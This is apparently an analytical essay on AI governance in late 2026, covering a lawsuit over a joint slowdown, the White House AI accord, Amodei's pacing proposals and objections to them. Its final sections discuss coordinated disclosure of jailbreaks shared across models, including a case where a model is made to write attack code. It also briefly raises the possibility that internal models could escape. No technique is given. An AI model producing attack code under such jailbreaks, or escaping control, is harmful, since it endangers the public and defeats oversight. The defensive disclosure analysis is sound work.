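The legal trouble he expected came six days later, when four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting Amodei's proposals (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs argue that a joint slowdown gives subscribers less for their money and replaces each company's responsibility with collective restraint, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. The case shows that companies can be sued even for publicly agreeing with an essay, which is far less than signing a contract to stop training.

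The White House accord of 29 September does not limit how fast companies train new models. It calls for internal controls, outside audits and an independent board committee at each company to oversee them. There is no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to aim for a first committee meeting by the end of January 2027.

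In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and would let officials block training or release if a model didn't meet safety standards for its capabilities. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successor, which would give people time to study the new model.

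Anthropic is trying out a short wait of 14 days, which doesn't apply to safety and security research. METR has found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows by about 8 per cent in 14 days, compared with about 40 to 70 per cent in 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work, even though a better way of training a model can improve both its safety and its capabilities.

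On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Would it slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | Only if it led to further action |
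| Amodei's first essay, September | Admit evaluators, then join common limits | Yes, if the limits were agreed |
| White House accord, September | Set up controls, an outside audit and a board committee | Not by itself |
| Amodei's second essay, November | Obey a law with tests, waiting periods and possible bans | Yes |
| OpenAI's memo, November | Prove its safeguards before each threshold | Yes, if proof took time |

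Of these measures, evaluators are the closest to being in place. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given evaluators some access, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have less than employees do, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. This may not matter much for checking a pause, since an evaluator could confirm that a large training run had stopped without learning how the model works. Judging whether a model is safe enough for training to resume requires much more information.

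### The case against slowing down together

David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were asking for rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford. He argued that a large developer can spread the cost of audits over one family of models, while businesses use many small custom models.

This is a good argument against applying the rules to every model. It is weaker against Amodei's proposal, which covers only companies at or near the frontier. But the narrower rules would miss smaller models, some of which people can download and strip of their safeguards. The dispute depends partly on whether the worst dangers come from a few very capable systems or from many cheaper ones.

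Under the administration's approach, each company sets its own pace. The accord's signatories agreed that every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" and said the controls and audits should give people more confidence, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

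The best argument for this approach is that a developer with sound controls shouldn't have to stop because a competitor's model failed a test. A joint pause would punish careful and careless companies alike, giving the careful ones less reason to stay careful. But much of the harm from a failure falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, so a company acting alone is likely to spend too little on prevention. Two companies may also share a fault without knowing it, in which case the one that passed its tests isn't necessarily the careful one.

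Competition from China is the other main objection. Amodei opposes a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, but he believes democratic countries have enough of a lead to slow down somewhat.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same concern. He thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so the agreement has to include China. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed, the US would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

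The disagreement is mostly about how long the safety work will take. An American slowdown could provide another year without giving up the lead, but if the work takes ten years, a slowdown without China would end with China ahead. Nobody can estimate the time needed with much confidence, and talks may take years, which is a reason to start negotiating early.

Some researchers would slow deployment but not research. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, says that developers should hold back systems whose risks they haven't addressed, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but continue the research needed to understand them. But a company could still have dangerous models internally, and outsiders might steal them or the models might escape.

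### When several models share a flaw

Suppose a tester finds a way to make one model write working attack code, and competing models turn out to have the same weakness. The developers need to find out which models are affected and repair them before attackers learn the technique, but they don't need to stop all their work.

Software developers handle such problems through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing the details. OpenAI did this when its agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, while testing its new training environments. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. OpenAI told Brotli's maintainers, who released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw.

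The case also shows that writing a fix isn't enough. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous. But they hadn't released a new version, so everyone who used the published program still had the flaw.

Language models are harder to repair in this way because they don't share a component that one maintainer can correct. Each developer has to train its own classifier or change its own model, then test the result. Copies people have already downloaded stay unrepaired.

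To find out who needs to know about a jailbreak, the tester could start by running the prompts on competing models, as Anthropic did after Amazon reported the jailbreak of Fable 5. Only the developers of affected models and a government laboratory that can confirm the result need the full technique. Others need only a warning about the kind of attack. The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting could help decide how quickly each developer must respond.

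The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already have a channel for such warnings. They announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, though Felstead notes that few details are public. Developers outside the group, including Chinese ones, would need another way to receive reports. Telling competitors about a flaw probably carries less antitrust risk than a joint pause, because no developer agrees to produce less. Developers should still leave prices, product plans and release dates out of their reports.

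Publishing the details of a flaw early helps attackers, but waiting increases the chance that someone else finds it. If there is an independent 1 per cent chance of this each day, the total chance is 13 per cent over two weeks and 26 per cent over 30 days. The developers could agree on a deadline of 30 days and shorten it if an attack appears. A deadline also gives slow developers a reason to hurry. If a downloadable model has the flaw, the developers could warn the public on that date but keep the exact prompts private for longer.

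**Should all developers release their repairs on the same day?** Suppose four developers need 3, 5, 10 and 30 days to prepare their repairs. If each releases its repair when it is ready, the models are exposed for a combined 48 days. If all wait for the slowest, the total is 120 days. But after an early release, attackers may notice what the repaired model has started to refuse and try it on the others. In this example, waiting would be better only if this more than tripled the harm per day on the unrepaired models.

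The developers should therefore usually release each repair as soon as it is ready and publish the explanation together at the end. They should all act on the same day only if the repair itself would reveal a severe attack. Even then, the slowest developer could temporarily block the affected kind of task so the others wouldn't have to wait 30 days.

Rolling back together is rarely a good response to a shared flaw, since the older models may have it too. An agreement to withdraw newer models would also limit output, so it would raise the same antitrust problem as a joint pause. But if one developer finds that its previous version does not have the flaw, it can roll back on its own. The others can then test their older versions before deciding whether to do the same.
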